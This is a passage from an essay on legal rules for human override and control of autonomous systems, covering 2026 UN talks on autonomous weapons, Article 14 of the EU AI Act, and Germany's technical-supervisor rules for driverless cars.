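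Dropping predictability from the text matters most to people who think control does not require an override. They rely on limits set in advance, and a commander can choose sensible limits only if she can predict what the weapon will do within them. The July draft prohibited using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires, and the final report still restricts systems that cannot comply with that law. But a text that affirms human control without mentioning predictability gives states little guidance on how to maintain control without an override.

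### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's member states met in November to decide what to do with the expert group's work. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol.

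*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Magnus Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate was narrowed. Løvold works for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, so his account is partisan. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", which was replaced with "elaborate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed. The states decide by consensus, so any one of them can also block a binding protocol in 2028. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly's First Committee in October.

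So no treaty yet expressly requires an override for autonomous weapons or expressly permits armies to do without one. States have to use the general law of war to work out whether they need one, and McFarland and Türkiye disagree about that law.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

European law is more explicit about civilian systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as programs that assess job applicants or decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

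Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
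- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The reference to a safe state accounts for machines that are dangerous to interrupt, such as a car in the fast lane. The Act also obliges deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules require most of what makes an ability to intervene effective, but they are less clear about the time available to intervene.

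The article is stricter about programs that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This puts humans in the loop, so a stop button would not satisfy the rule. Lawmakers can waive the requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate.

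The EU has postponed these duties on providers. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts. Until then there will be little evidence about whether Green's criticism, that people often cannot do what oversight rules expect of them, applies to Article 14.

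### Driverless cars in Germany

Cars fall under separate approval rules, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly. Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed cars without a human driver in approved operating areas since 2021. Each car must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the driving function during operation and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor can sit in a control room and does not have to watch the car constantly.

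If a broken-down van blocks the lane and the car could pass it only by crossing a solid line, the car puts itself in a state of minimal risk, normally by stopping somewhere safe. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor data about the scene. If the supervisor approves, the car drives around the van by itself. In some other cases the supervisor can specify a manoeuvre, but the role does not include remote steering or braking. The car must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse it if it would endanger anyone. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's suggestion that a car should reject some orders is already partly law in Germany, though only for safety. That rule would not settle how the car should respond to John, who wanted to drive past a wreck.

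The supervisor can do little about a sudden danger. The driver in the earlier example had about 1.9 seconds to brake for an obstacle, and someone in a control room who is not watching has no chance of reacting in that time. German law relies on the car's design and testing for emergencies, and on the supervisor for problems that can wait until the car has stopped.

If its radio link fails, a self-driving car must bring itself to a state of minimal risk instead of carrying on. An army could likewise build a munition that shuts down when it loses contact with its commander, but an enemy could then disarm it by jamming the signal.

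### Where the rules differ

| Rule or proposal | Must somebody be able to intervene during operation? | Who | Exceptions and alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes, 2016 | Yes | A human, a process or another system | None stated, but a machine may do it |
| ICRC position, 2021 | Yes, together with advance limits | Human supervisors | None stated |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Not for every weapon | Trained operators | Senior review; the weapon may end the engagement itself |
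| Law of war, according to McFarland | Enough to meet legal duties | Those responsible for the attack | People tolerate some missiles and mines |
| UN expert group, 2026 | States disagree | Not settled | Türkiye accepts parameters authorised beforehand |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, from 2027 or 2028 | Trained staff of the deployer | Only as appropriate and proportionate |
| German Road Traffic Act | Yes, at all times | The technical supervisor | No constant watching |

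The clearest demands for a stop function apply to civilian machines. Hiring software needs one and some weapons do not, even though a weapon can do far more harm. The difference is partly practical, because a hiring program can usually stop without hurting anyone, whereas a munition may be out of contact or too fast to stop. Armies have also long used projectiles that nobody can recall. The difference is also partly political, because the states that build autonomous weapons can block stricter rules in Geneva. These reasons help explain why the rules differ, but they do not show that weapons need less control.

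Rules more readily allow limits set in advance to replace the ability to intervene when a human has chosen the specific target or when the weapon soon becomes harmless. The munition on its twenty-minute mission resembles the drifting mines regulated in 1907, which may stay dangerous for up to an hour.

### What a legal requirement proves about control

A law that requires an override does not show that having one is part of what control is. Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is an instrumental reason for requiring an override. It also requires one only where proportionate, which fits badly with the claim that an override is part of control itself. A legislator can sensibly waive a precaution that is disproportionate in a particular case, but if an override were part of what oversight is, waiving it would mean waiving oversight.

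A law that permits unstoppable weapons also doesn't show that people control them. The American directive requires judgment, and a commander can exercise judgment about something she will no longer control. The treaty of 1907 permits a drifting mine to remain active for up to an hour after the person who laid it "ceases to control" it. This wording favours the constitutive claim, because it treats control as ending while the weapon is still dangerous. It is only weak evidence, though, because the treaty was not meant to define control, and the phrase may refer only to physical possession of the mine.

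The Geneva texts are weaker evidence still, because states chose wording they could all sign even though they meant different things by it. Such a text can't decide what control is, since deleting "predictable" on the last night of the September talks did not change the concept.

A legal duty to intervene can make someone responsible for failing to stop a machine, but it cannot give that person the time to stop it. German law, for example, requires the technical supervisor to respond to the car's requests for help, so a supervisor who ignores one is at fault in a way that a passer-by would not be.
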